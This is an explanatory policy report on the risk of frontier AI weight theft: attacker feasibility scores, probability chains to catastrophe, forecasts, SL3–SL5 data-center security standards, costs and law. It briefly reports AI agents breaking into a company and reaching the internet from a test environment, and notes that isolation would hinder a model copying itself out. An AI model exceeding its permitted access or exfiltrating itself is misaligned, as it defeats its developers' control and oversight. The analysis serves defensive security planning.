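Biology and code-breaking rank close together on strength of evidence. Two companies have used AI to find real weaknesses in cryptography, which is better established than anything known about AI and biological weapons. Biology still ranks higher because researchers have published experiments that others can examine, and because natural pandemics show how much harm a successful attack could do. If the government discloses that the cryptographic weaknesses allow a practical attack, code-breaking will move up.

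This ranking of the worst cases depends on measuring harm by deaths. If the measure were economic cost, a general loss of trust in signatures and payments could rank above a long blackout. Strategic harm ranks first because its effects could be both global and permanent, whereas societies have recovered from terrible epidemics. People who think loss of control is impossible would rank biological harm first.

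## How likely is the whole chain?

The chance that somebody steals a frontier model is much higher than the chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe. A foreign intelligence service could copy a model, study it for years and never harm anyone with it. People often mistakenly treat evidence of weak security as evidence that many people will die. There is little evidence about theft, and even less about what would follow.

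### What RAND's feasibility scores measure

RAND's 2024 study has the most systematic estimates of what attackers can do. RAND scored five classes of attacker on each of 38 methods of attack, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility). The score is roughly the chance that a single operation using that method would succeed. For example, RAND said in announcing the study that an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the victim's AI software, while the best-resourced state would have more than an 80 percent chance.

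Each score combines the chances that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that he is willing to do so despite the cost and risk. It also describes whichever member of the class is best at that method. At OC3, the score for hacking might reflect a criminal gang, and the score for getting into the building might reflect a disgruntled employee, so the class may look more capable overall than any real group in it.

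These scores cover single steps against a company with only basic security, so they are not the chance of a whole theft. Suppose a theft takes three steps and all must succeed. An attacker with an 80 percent chance at each step succeeds 51 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent chance succeeds 0.8 percent of the time. A fourfold advantage at each step becomes a 64-fold advantage overall. But an attacker can often choose among several methods for a step and needs only one to work.

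RAND thought its scores might be too low, partly because leading states probably have methods that the experts had never heard of. The scores also date from 2024, before AI agents could break into a company, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. But the leading developers' security is now much better than basic, so some of the scores are probably too high for them.

### How repeated attempts add up

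A persistent attacker will try more than once. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Ten independent tries at 10 percent each give 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent.

Even good security can fail against repeated attempts. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean (2025) counts a company as secure against a class of attacker if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping an attempt to steal its model weights within two months. If such a company faced twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one theft would be 64 percent.

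Real attempts are rarely independent, so the true figure can be lower or higher. The table shows four ways ten attempts could be related. In each case, the chance of success on the first attempt is 10 percent.

| How the attempts are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| The target has a 10 percent chance of being easy to rob and is otherwise impossible to rob | 10% |
| Defenders learn from each failure and halve the chance of the next attempt | 19% |
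| The attempts are independent | 65% |
| The attacker learns from each failure and gains two percentage points each time | 88% |

In the top row, trying again doesn't help, because whatever stopped the first attempt will stop the rest. The second and fourth rows differ in who learns from a failure. A company that notices an attempt can close that route to all attackers. If it notices nothing, the attacker keeps any stolen passwords and knows what didn't work. So good monitoring is valuable even when the attempt would have failed without it.

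The chance of a theft also rises with the number of developers who have a model worth stealing. If five developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of losing a model, the chance that at least one did would be 41 percent. Security differs between developers, and Bengio and colleagues report that some have made no public commitments to protect their weights. A thief who would settle for any good model can target the company with the weakest security, but one who wants the most dangerous model has to get past the security of whichever company owns it.

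### What forecasters have said

Very few people have published forecasts of weight theft, and none of the forecasts is strong evidence. The most widely quoted, published by Dean, comes from a workshop on AI security in Berkeley in November 2024. Of 27 participants, 21 (78 percent) agreed that a state "will most likely steal" frontier weights from an American company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. The 78 percent is the share of participants who thought a theft more likely than not, rather than their estimate of its probability. People who attend such workshops are also probably more worried than other security specialists.

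In the *AI 2027* scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027. Dean expected the American government to find out within a month. Ten participants in another poll, in January 2025, were slightly less confident. They gave a 46.9 percent chance that the government would find out within a month if a state stole a model that year. If they are right, a theft is about as likely as not to stay hidden through its first month, when a warning would be most useful.

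Dean projected that the leading American company would have reached about level 3 by December 2026, on his own version of RAND's scale. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, which is close to his projection. This gives some support to his judgement about security, but it has little bearing on whether China will attempt the theft.

Forecasting sites have hosted narrower questions. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, traders in May 2026 gave a 41 percent chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose a theft of its weights before 2027. An automated trader estimated a much lower chance, because a thief had to succeed and had to take weights specifically, and the company had to announce it. By early December none of the four was known to have disclosed such a theft. The question is a poor measure of theft itself, because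 a company may not announce one.

*Forecasting AI Futures*, a set of questions on Metaculus, another forecasting site, includes one on whether anyone will steal or leak a leading developer's weights before 2030. Only seven people had answered it by October 2025, too few to be useful. In September 2026, 14 forecasters on another Metaculus question gave a 7 percent chance of confirmation before 2027 that OpenAI's agents had taken any of its weights during the Hugging Face incident.

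The best-supported of these forecasts is also the narrowest. In 2022, 57 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1 percent chance that the weights of Meta's OPT-175B would become public through a leak or hack by 2023. The weights did not become public that way, but about two months after the question closed, somebody leaked another Meta model, LLaMA. The chance of a leak or hack can be very low for one model over eight months and still be much higher for at least one of many models over several years.

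### From a theft to a catastrophe

The chance of a catastrophe is the product of three probabilities: that a model is stolen, that it reaches someone willing or reckless enough to cause mass harm, and that this person succeeds. The second and third apply only if the earlier steps have happened. The two sets of figures below cover a few years and are invented to show which probability matters most.

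| | Theft | Willing or reckless holder | Success at mass harm | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 20% | 2% | 5% | 0.02% |
| High estimate | 70% | 20% | 20% | 2.8% |

The high estimate is 140 times the low one, although none of the figures behind it looks absurd. The chance of theft accounts for a factor of 3.5, the chance of success for a factor of 4, and the chance that the holder is willing or reckless for a factor of 10. If theft were certain, the low estimate would rise only to 0.1 percent. If theft stayed at 20 percent but the chance of a willing or reckless holder rose from 2 percent to 20 percent, the low estimate would rise to 0.2 percent. Evidence about who would end up with a stolen model is therefore more useful than further evidence that data centers are insecure, although most of the published research is about security.

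The chance of success depends on the threshold for catastrophe, so an estimate for California's threshold can't be reused for a pandemic. The table also leaves out the possibility that the same harm would have happened without the theft. If there were a 50 percent chance of that, for example because an equally capable free model was about to appear, both results would halve.

Because the numbers multiply, halving any one of them halves the total. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading, has a similar structure. In Sytsma's analysis, such an attempt fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Sytsma concludes that, in the long run, who controls the models matters less than who controls the things people need to do harm with them. For a biological weapon, those would include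 laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA.

Some expert forecasts are relevant to the later steps, although they don't mention theft. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the views of 46 experts and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

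The experts also considered a world in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. They estimated the yearly risk in that world at 1.25 percent. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent if developers kept the best models closed and protected them against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's restrictions), and DNA suppliers screened customers and orders. A stolen model that spread widely would undo the developers' precautions but not the screening, so on these estimates it could add at most 0.85 percentage points to the yearly risk. If the chance of such a theft and spread were 10 percent, the expected increase would be at most 0.085 points a year.

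The laboratory trial from the summer of 2025 showed that that year's models were nowhere near enabling half of non-experts to succeed. But *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting developers' internal models, describes a sudden jump in biological abilities as plausible, like the one Mythos made in hacking. If that happened, the chance of success could rise much faster than the chance of theft.

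### Those who can steal rarely want mass death

A leading state that stole an AI system should be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with it, deliberately or through recklessness, because it has too much to lose. The few groups that want mass death can seldom steal from a well-guarded data center. The main reason for optimism is probably that few actors are both able to steal a system and willing to risk a catastrophe with it.

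A proper estimate uses a separate probability for each kind of thief that the thief would cause a catastrophe or let the model pass to someone who would. It is wrong to multiply the chance that a state steals a model by the share of extremists who would misuse one, because the two figures describe different groups.

States' restraint is also limited because it depends on fear of the consequences. Japan's army spread plague in Chinese towns during the Second World War, and in 1988 Iraq killed thousands of people in the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons. In both cases the victims could do little to retaliate in kind. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief wouldn't face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to deploy their models safely. That applies even to a careful government, which would have no customers to lose if it ran a stolen model unsafely.

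### How a stolen model could cross the gap

A state that steals a model may lose it to somebody else, as the NSA lost its hacking tools. Suppose a government has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with a stolen model itself, and a 10 percent chance of losing a copy while the model is still better than freely available ones. If half of such leaks reach someone who wants to cause mass harm, they add 5 percentage points to the chance that someone who has the model is willing to cause a catastrophe, five times as much as the government's own intentions add.

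A copy that anyone can download will almost certainly reach someone hostile, but many hostile people couldn't do much with it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes so much expertise that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. The same should apply to a leaked closed model of similar size. A public leak therefore makes it more likely that someone willing to misuse the model will have it, but lowers the average holder's chance of success.

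**Resale.** Stolen technology can also be resold. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took uranium centrifuge designs from his employer in the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons program. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. All the known buyers were governments, which fits the view that even reckless sellers avoid terrorists. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in a 2013 article that states wouldn't give nuclear weapons to terrorists, because investigators would very probably trace an attack back to them. That deterrent is weaker for a stolen AI model, because nuclear material carries physical traces of its origin, while a copied file is the same whoever passed it on, unless the developer marked each copy differently.

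An insider with the right access doesn't need a state's resources. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't settle whether he was responsible. If the FBI was right, a man with access to a state laboratory caused deaths that the state did not intend.

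Spies are much more common than employees who would steal a model in order to kill people. In January 2025, the ten participants in Dean's poll gave a 51 percent chance that 200 carefully chosen researchers on an American government AI project would include at least one spy or coerced person. This implies a chance of about 0.36 percent for each researcher, and about 97 percent that a group of 1,000 includes at least one. If only one employee in 100,000 would steal a model in order to kill people, the chance that a group of 1,000 includes one is about 1 percent. Both results assume that the risks are independent, which they aren't if a foreign service recruits several people at once.

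Screening could lower both figures. According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, the former researcher Jacob Coxon considers vetting at AI companies minimal compared with that at defence contractors. But background checks are better at finding foreign ties or debts than at predicting which employee will become violent five years later.

AI could help small groups that want to do harm become capable of stealing AI systems. This would raise both the chance that a system is stolen and the chance that whoever holds it is willing to do harm with it. These chances multiply, so if both doubled, the risk would be four times as high. However, defenders can use the same tools and have the advantage of knowing their own systems.

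A government that expects to lose a war has less to fear from retaliation, and its enemy's power grid becomes an obvious target. That government might also have stolen a model years earlier, with no plan to use it. An estimate based on how states behave in peacetime is therefore too low for a period that might include a major war. But the war itself would cause much of the killing, and only the deaths that the model added would be attributable to the theft.

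None of these routes to a willing or reckless holder has a measured probability. Onward leaks and insiders have the best precedents, and neither would require a change in what governments want. They are a good reason to put the chance of such a holder well above the chance that a state would choose mass killing, but they don't show whether the chance of such a holder is nearer 2 percent or 20 percent.

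### Is a small probability worth acting on?

Many people who worry about a stolen model think a catastrophe is unlikely but argue that it is still worth preventing. They reason from expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, a 0.02 percent chance amounts to 200 expected deaths, and a 2.8 percent chance to 28,000. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, even though they will probably never have a fire.

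Better security is worth only the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a measure costs $100 million and halves the chance of theft, and the catastrophe is a blackout that costs $243 billion, as in the main scenario from Lloyd's and Cambridge. The measure would save an average of $24 million on the low estimate, which is too little to justify its cost, and $3.4 billion on the high estimate, which is many times its cost.

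Richard Posner, an American judge who wrote *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), suggested working backwards from a measure's cost when nobody knows the probability. In this example, the measure pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the blackout by at least 0.04 percentage points. People who can't agree on the risk may still agree on whether it is large enough to be lowered by that much.

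A developer would get a different answer, because it would count mainly its own losses. If a theft had a 20 percent chance of happening and would cost the company $1 billion in business, halving that chance would be worth $100 million to the company, just enough to pay for the measure. It would have no commercial reason to buy a second measure that protected only the public. This is a standard argument for government action. Nevo also argues that market forces alone won't solve the problem, even though AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property.

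Critics object that small, unmeasured probabilities can justify anything. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger promises Pascal an enormous reward in return for his wallet. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a minute chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. Similarly, someone could claim 8,000 expected deaths from a stolen model by giving it a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, without any evidence for that probability.

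The same arithmetic can support the opposite policy. Strict secrecy might slow vaccine development or frighten a rival government into a dangerous race, and someone could give those outcomes a one-in-a-million chance too. When nobody has measured either probability, the comparison depends mostly on which danger someone thought of first.

One old remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men didn't worry about it. By his standard even the low estimate of 1 in 5,000 is just large enough to count, though a slightly lower guess for any of its three figures could put it below the threshold. The high estimate, about 1 in 36, is an ordinary risk that people insure against, so the problem of Pascal's mugger doesn't arise. The objection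 is therefore much stronger against arguments that depend on a minute chance of human extinction than against the claim that a theft could plausibly lead to a smaller catastrophe.

The other remedy is better evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for more precise accounts of how AI would increase physical harm, and for realistic tests with proper controls, instead of policies that rely on poorly designed assessments. Such evidence can reduce disagreement. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after the forecasters saw the results of the 2025 laboratory trial and one another's answers. This shows that the forecasters responded to evidence, though it doesn't prove that they were right.

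No similar trial can show whether an intelligence service would lose a stolen model or what a government would do with one in a war. Only rough estimates are available for those questions, but anyone who decides not to act is also assuming that the risk is low.

Regular forecasting could at least make the estimates less arbitrary. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that AI-based evaluators estimate the chance of specific dangerous events one, three, six and twelve months ahead, and that regulators act when the estimates are too high. Theft could be one of those events, and the evaluators' record on common incidents would, over time, show how far to trust their forecasts of rare ones. But the evaluators would need access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes, which would make them a very attractive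 target for the same thieves.

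## Can the facilities be secured in time, and at what cost?

An AI company can probably complete its defences against criminals within a year. Defences against a leading state take several years because they depend on buildings, chips and vetted staff that nobody can get quickly. Models improve much faster. If free models continue to match the best closed ones within four to seven months, a secure building that takes three years to finish will come too late to protect the models that exist when work begins, because anyone will be able to download better ones by the time it opens. The case for starting now therefore depends on how good the reasons are for expecting future models to be much more dangerous than today's.

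### Stopping criminals and insiders

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security controls against 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from a NIST catalogue, so many security teams and auditors already know the format. RAND designed the controls to be phased in over six to twelve months.

The planners estimate that a company that began putting the 262 controls in place on August 25, 2026, the day of publication, would finish between February and August 2027, but no company appears to have announced that it has finished. OpenAI and Anthropic, at or just below SL3, should have less left to do than a company starting from scratch. But the last controls may take the longest, since limits on who can copy weights change how researchers work every day.

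A company can tighten its security without a new building. Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims* describes changes that OpenAI reportedly sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI moved important technology to offline computers, put fingerprint scanners on office doors and blocked outside internet connections unless someone had approved them. Even so, its agents reached the internet from a test environment in July 2026, through a server that OpenAI had left open on purpose.

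SL4 should stop most routine operations by leading states. It might be enough for a company ranked 400th on China's list of targets, according to Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research. In his February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he said he expected the top AI companies to be much nearer the top of the list and to need SL5.

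### A data center that only answers questions

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 facility that would run finished models but not train them. The design divides the site's systems into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction. A typical diode is an optical fibre with only a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. An intruder who sends commands through such a link can't get anything back through it.

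Questions and answers still have to cross the site's boundary. RAND wants the rules for those crossings to be formally verified, which means proving mathematically that a program or circuit does exactly what its specification requires. Such proofs are much easier for small, simple components, which is one reason to leave out unnecessary features. The proofs don't protect against attacks the specification overlooks, such as reading the radio signals a chip gives off.

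In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Comer, who works at RAND, and Young approached the same problem by listing the losses a site must prevent and then removing every step and feature the site didn't need. The table lists their five design choices and adds the likely consequences for users.

| Design question | Their choice | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| When is the system available? | Intermittently, for work that can wait | No chatbot that answers at all hours |
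| What software and connections does it have? | Fixed software, no networking | No web searches, and slow updates |
| What sort of design is it? | Custom and special-purpose | Little use for other work |
| What may enter the building? | Restricted physical inputs | Slow repairs and chip replacements |
| How many people are on site? | As few as possible | Fewer possible spies, but also fewer hands when something breaks |

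Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center can improve its security only up to a point. If they are right, most existing facilities can't reach SL5 no matter how much their owners spend on security software.

A site with fixed software would also run older models. If it installed a brand-new model once a year, its model would be six months old on average, about as far behind the frontier as open-weight models are now. That delay may be acceptable to a military planner who needs secrecy, but hardly to a company that sells the best model available. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

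RAND also says that such sites can be built today with proven technologies, although it concluded in a 2024 study that SL5 was impossible at the time. Both judgements can be right because the new design does much less than a working AI company needs. But RAND's next step is a detailed design and a prototype, so the component technologies have been proven but a complete facility has not.

### The SL5 Task Force

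The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, has the harder aim of protecting a developer's research and training as well as its finished models. It grew out of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets a target that by 2028 or 2029, a developer should be able to move its most sensitive work to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

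The draft puts every machine that handles a protected model's weights in a "weight enclave", a part of the network that lies within one building and runs only approved, digitally signed code. Researchers would do most of their work on a wider network, which has no connection to the internet but can link several sites. Data moving between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

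Hardware would limit how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. A courier who carries two terabytes once a day moves as much data as a 185-megabit-per-second connection running all day. Delay is a bigger problem than volume, because chips that train a model together normally combine their changes to the weights after every step. If a step takes ten seconds, two sites that exchange drives daily would each run 8,640 steps between exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges as a speculative idea and accept that training across several sites may prove infeasible.

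The buildings would resemble government rooms for handling top-secret intelligence. They would have continuous walls, no wireless devices, and at least two people with the highest clearance inside whenever anyone is working. Cabinets around the chips would weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion.

The task force has made real progress on a draft standard, but there is no sign yet of a real SL5 data center. It had about 40 members in May 2025, and by March 2026 its technical group alone had about 100, including engineers from frontier developers. The security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic contributed to the draft, though this doesn't mean they endorse it. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page for applicants to a research training program, lists a second version of the standard and work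 with NIST on voluntary rules among the next tasks. MATS also reports that the team is building mock SL5 data centers with frontier developers.

Security Level 5 (SL5) is mainly meant to protect a company that is close to fully automating AI research, which OpenAI expects to do by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that on the current path, SL5 will probably arrive after 2028.

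Informal ratings of the developers also suggest slow progress. In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, the task force's leader estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3 (Thiergart, 2025). In December 2026, the Financial Times' sources put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. These judgements come from different people with different evidence, so they don't measure progress precisely. But if the companies have gained less than one level in almost three years, they would have to move much faster to gain two more by 2029, and the higher levels are harder to reach.

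### What a company can add later

IAPS warns that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features cannot be added later. The draft standard concentrates on those features because a company must plan them years ahead. The table draws on the draft standard, but the judgements about shielded cabinets and about rules and monitoring are inferences.

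| Measure | Can a company add it to a finished data center? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules, second approvals and monitoring | Yes, within months | They consist mostly of software and procedures |
| Vetted staff | Yes, but slowly | Background checks take time, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois limit monitoring |
| Shielded cabinets | Probably, if there is enough space and cooling | They are equipment, not part of the structure |
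| Shielded rooms and filtered power | Only with major rebuilding | The shield has to enclose the whole room, including every pipe and cable |
| Security features inside AI chips | Only by replacing the chips | Designers must include them before manufacture |

Chips may be the bottleneck. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the feature that keeps the host computer out of the memory of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the host's processor. An SL5 chip would have to enforce this itself, even against an intruder with full control of the host. NVIDIA's protections also don't cover physical attacks. A company that wants better chips in 2029 therefore has to persuade a manufacturer to design them well before then. Walls are harder to change once they are built, but chips wear out or become obsolete within years, so the company has another chance to improve their security each time it replaces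 them.

Facilities now under construction will probably never reach SL5 as a whole unless their owners planned for it. A developer could still train and run most of its models there and reserve a few purpose-built sites for the dangerous ones. But a frontier model may need more chips than the secure sites have, and the developer would then have to choose between leaving expensive, less secure buildings idle and moving its most dangerous model into them. Nevo recommends a study of which existing sites could be upgraded, so nobody seems to know yet how many could.

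### Why companies spend too little

Companies don't bear all of the public harm from an attack on their models. In an example from Nevo, a foreign state plants a hidden weakness in a model to exploit in a war. The weakness doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to pay to find it.

Competition is the other reason. Suppose a company is four months ahead of its nearest competitor, and strict security would slow its research by 20 percent, or 2.4 months over a year. Suppose also that a theft would wipe out the whole lead. Security that prevents all thefts would then be worth the delay to the company only if the yearly chance of a theft is at least 60 percent. With a slowdown of 5 percent, the threshold is 15 percent. These figures are invented and leave out harm to the public, but they show why a sensible manager might reject security that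 society needs.

The best argument for a common rule is that if every competitor had to slow down equally, none would fall behind the others. However, a national rule wouldn't bind foreign competitors.

Ladish thought commercial incentives could take companies to SL3 and perhaps some of them to SL4, but not to SL5. His rough guess was that SL5 would take a third of an AI company's budget. Nevo puts full-scale SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars. If they cost $30 billion over three years, and the industry spent $300 billion a year on data centers, the buildings would add about 3 percent to that spending. The estimates differ so much partly because, besides the buildings, a company has to pay for guards, vetting, redesigned software and the time its researchers lose.

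Governments could pay for some of this. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts, and its agenda includes public investment in protections that companies can't justify commercially. Some of the authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from the advice. Thiergart instead suggested rewarding companies that reach a certain level of security, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules.

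### What the law requires

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a developer to reach a particular level on RAND's scale. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

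The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that signs it must state which attackers it intends to stop and protect its models accordingly. The list must include at least insiders and outsiders without state backing, so a company can follow the code without claiming to stop a leading state. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. Signatories have five days to report a serious breach such as the exfiltration of weights.

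California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The developer chooses how strong the protection is. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 1 percent of what it costs to develop a leading model. As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident.

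Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime in the United States, but federal law has no general rule on how well an AI company must guard its weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected those models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That December, Congress told the Defense Department to develop security requirements for the AI it buys and write them into contracts. These requirements could have a wide effect because most leading developers want military customers, but they apply only to the department's suppliers.

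The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for secure AI infrastructure but doesn't require it. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes building on the plan with voluntary NIST standards for frontier developers. Voluntary standards are quicker to agree on, and a government can make them binding later through contracts or law. But they don't solve the competitive problem, because a company that ignores them spends less than rivals that comply.

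### Slower research

Brianna Rosen told the Financial Times that isolating systems and restricting staff would slow model improvement and have a real economic cost, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. Under the draft standard, for example, a researcher who wants to examine a protected model's weights couldn't type a command and look at the result, because every program would first have to pass testing and receive a signature. An idea that takes ten minutes to try today could take days.

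Thiergart argued in 2025 that companies couldn't simply copy government practice because official clearances take too long, many of the best engineers aren't American citizens, and few would move to a remote desert site. She also thought the extreme secrecy governments keep between teams would reduce productivity too much. The draft addresses some of these problems by letting staff in city offices work on the wider network and try out code there.

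Nevo responds by proposing that government and industry develop the tools and buildings now but use them only when a model becomes important enough, so that research wouldn't slow in the meantime. This is sensible, but a company might not learn that a model is dangerous until after training it. If the company then needs six months to switch to SL5, the model will spend those months under weaker protection. Those months may be most of the time before free models catch up, which is when a theft matters most.

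A company would therefore have to use the option before training the model, accepting a certain slowdown to guard against a danger that was still only predicted. Nevo partly addresses this by proposing small pilot sites that could take in a finished model in an emergency. The sites would protect the weights from then on, but they wouldn't help if someone had already stolen a copy.

### Less scrutiny and more concentrated power

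A model secured this way is also harder for outsiders to examine. Daily Sabah reported that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems on the same day as the Financial Times report. Each evaluator with deep access is another possible insider threat. Under the draft standard, the company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues list the question of whether this gives meaningful assurance as open.

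Some people are trying to let outsiders examine AI systems while keeping those systems secure. The *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce*, a project of the British defence think tank RUSI, brings developers and evaluators together to work out the risks of outside access and how to limit them. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes data centers whose condition outsiders can verify. Chips would produce signed records of what software they run, and the operator would combine these with tamper-evident cameras and entry logs. An inspector could then confirm, without seeing the weights, that nobody had changed the machines. This would help inspectors check the building, but evaluators who want to know whether a model is deceptive would still need to work with the model itself.

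Strong security could also concentrate power. If only a few companies can afford SL5, smaller ones held to the same rules won't be able to develop the most capable models. Nevo wants the government to own the full-scale facilities and run them with private partners, like America's national laboratories. If those were the only buildings where such models may run, the government could also decide who uses them and whether to use them against its own citizens.

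The draft's rule that two people must approve sensitive operations limits what one rogue employee or executive can do. *AI Integrity* adds checks for secret changes to a model, such as making it loyal to one person. Neither measure protects against a government or board that changes the rules openly. Limiting SL5 to models above a high threshold of danger would not affect most of the industry. Poor security wouldn't give the public more power, because the most likely thief is another government.

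### Can anything in daily use resist a leading state?

Some experts doubt that this spending would secure the facilities. IAPS notes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems. Ladish's talk gives two examples. Chinese hackers stole designs for the American F-35 fighter, partly through contractors with weaker security. They also took 22 million records from the agency that manages federal employees, including the forms on which people seeking security clearances list their debts and foreign contacts.

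The second theft shows a risk in the draft standard, which would have staff fill in a private version of the same form. A company could use the answers to identify staff whom a spy might blackmail, but a spy who stole the answers could do the same.

The draft acknowledges that it is still uncertain whether private companies can vet people well enough, whether suitable chips will be ready, and whether even double encryption can protect long-distance links from a state. Even a site that reached SL5 might not stop every top-priority operation.

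But the worst precedents differ from a weight enclave, which keeps everything in one building, whereas the F-35 designs were spread across many companies. Stuxnet's makers also only had to get a small program into an isolated plant, while a thief has to get terabytes out, past a limit built into the hardware. An isolated site is therefore probably better at preventing theft than sabotage. The same barriers would also hinder a model trying to copy itself out.

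The defences only have to hold until freely available models catch up with the one being protected. They would have to hold much longer for a model whose most dangerous abilities nobody else can reproduce or is willing to release, which is also the model a leading state would spend the most to steal.
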